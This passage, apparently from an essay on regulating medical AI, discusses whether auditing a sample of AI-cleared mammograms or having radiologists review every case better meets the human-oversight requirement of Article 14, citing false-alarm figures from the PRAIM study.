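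The main objection to an audit is that it comes too late for the patient whose case went wrong. If the AI clears a woman with cancer, the hospital may discover the mistake in time to protect others but not her. Review of every case at least gives her a chance, though how much of one depends on the task. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 94 healthy women for each cancer they found among the exams the AI had tagged normal. Some societies might accept that many false alarms, and others might prefer to use the radiologists' time on women at higher risk. The choice depends on values as well as accuracy, and a regulator shouldn't leave it to the software's manufacturer.

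Supervising the record alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, which also requires that overseers be able to reverse the system's output in a particular case. A hospital that no longer reviewed every mammogram would still need a radiologist who could reopen a case if a woman found a lump or her doctor questioned the result.
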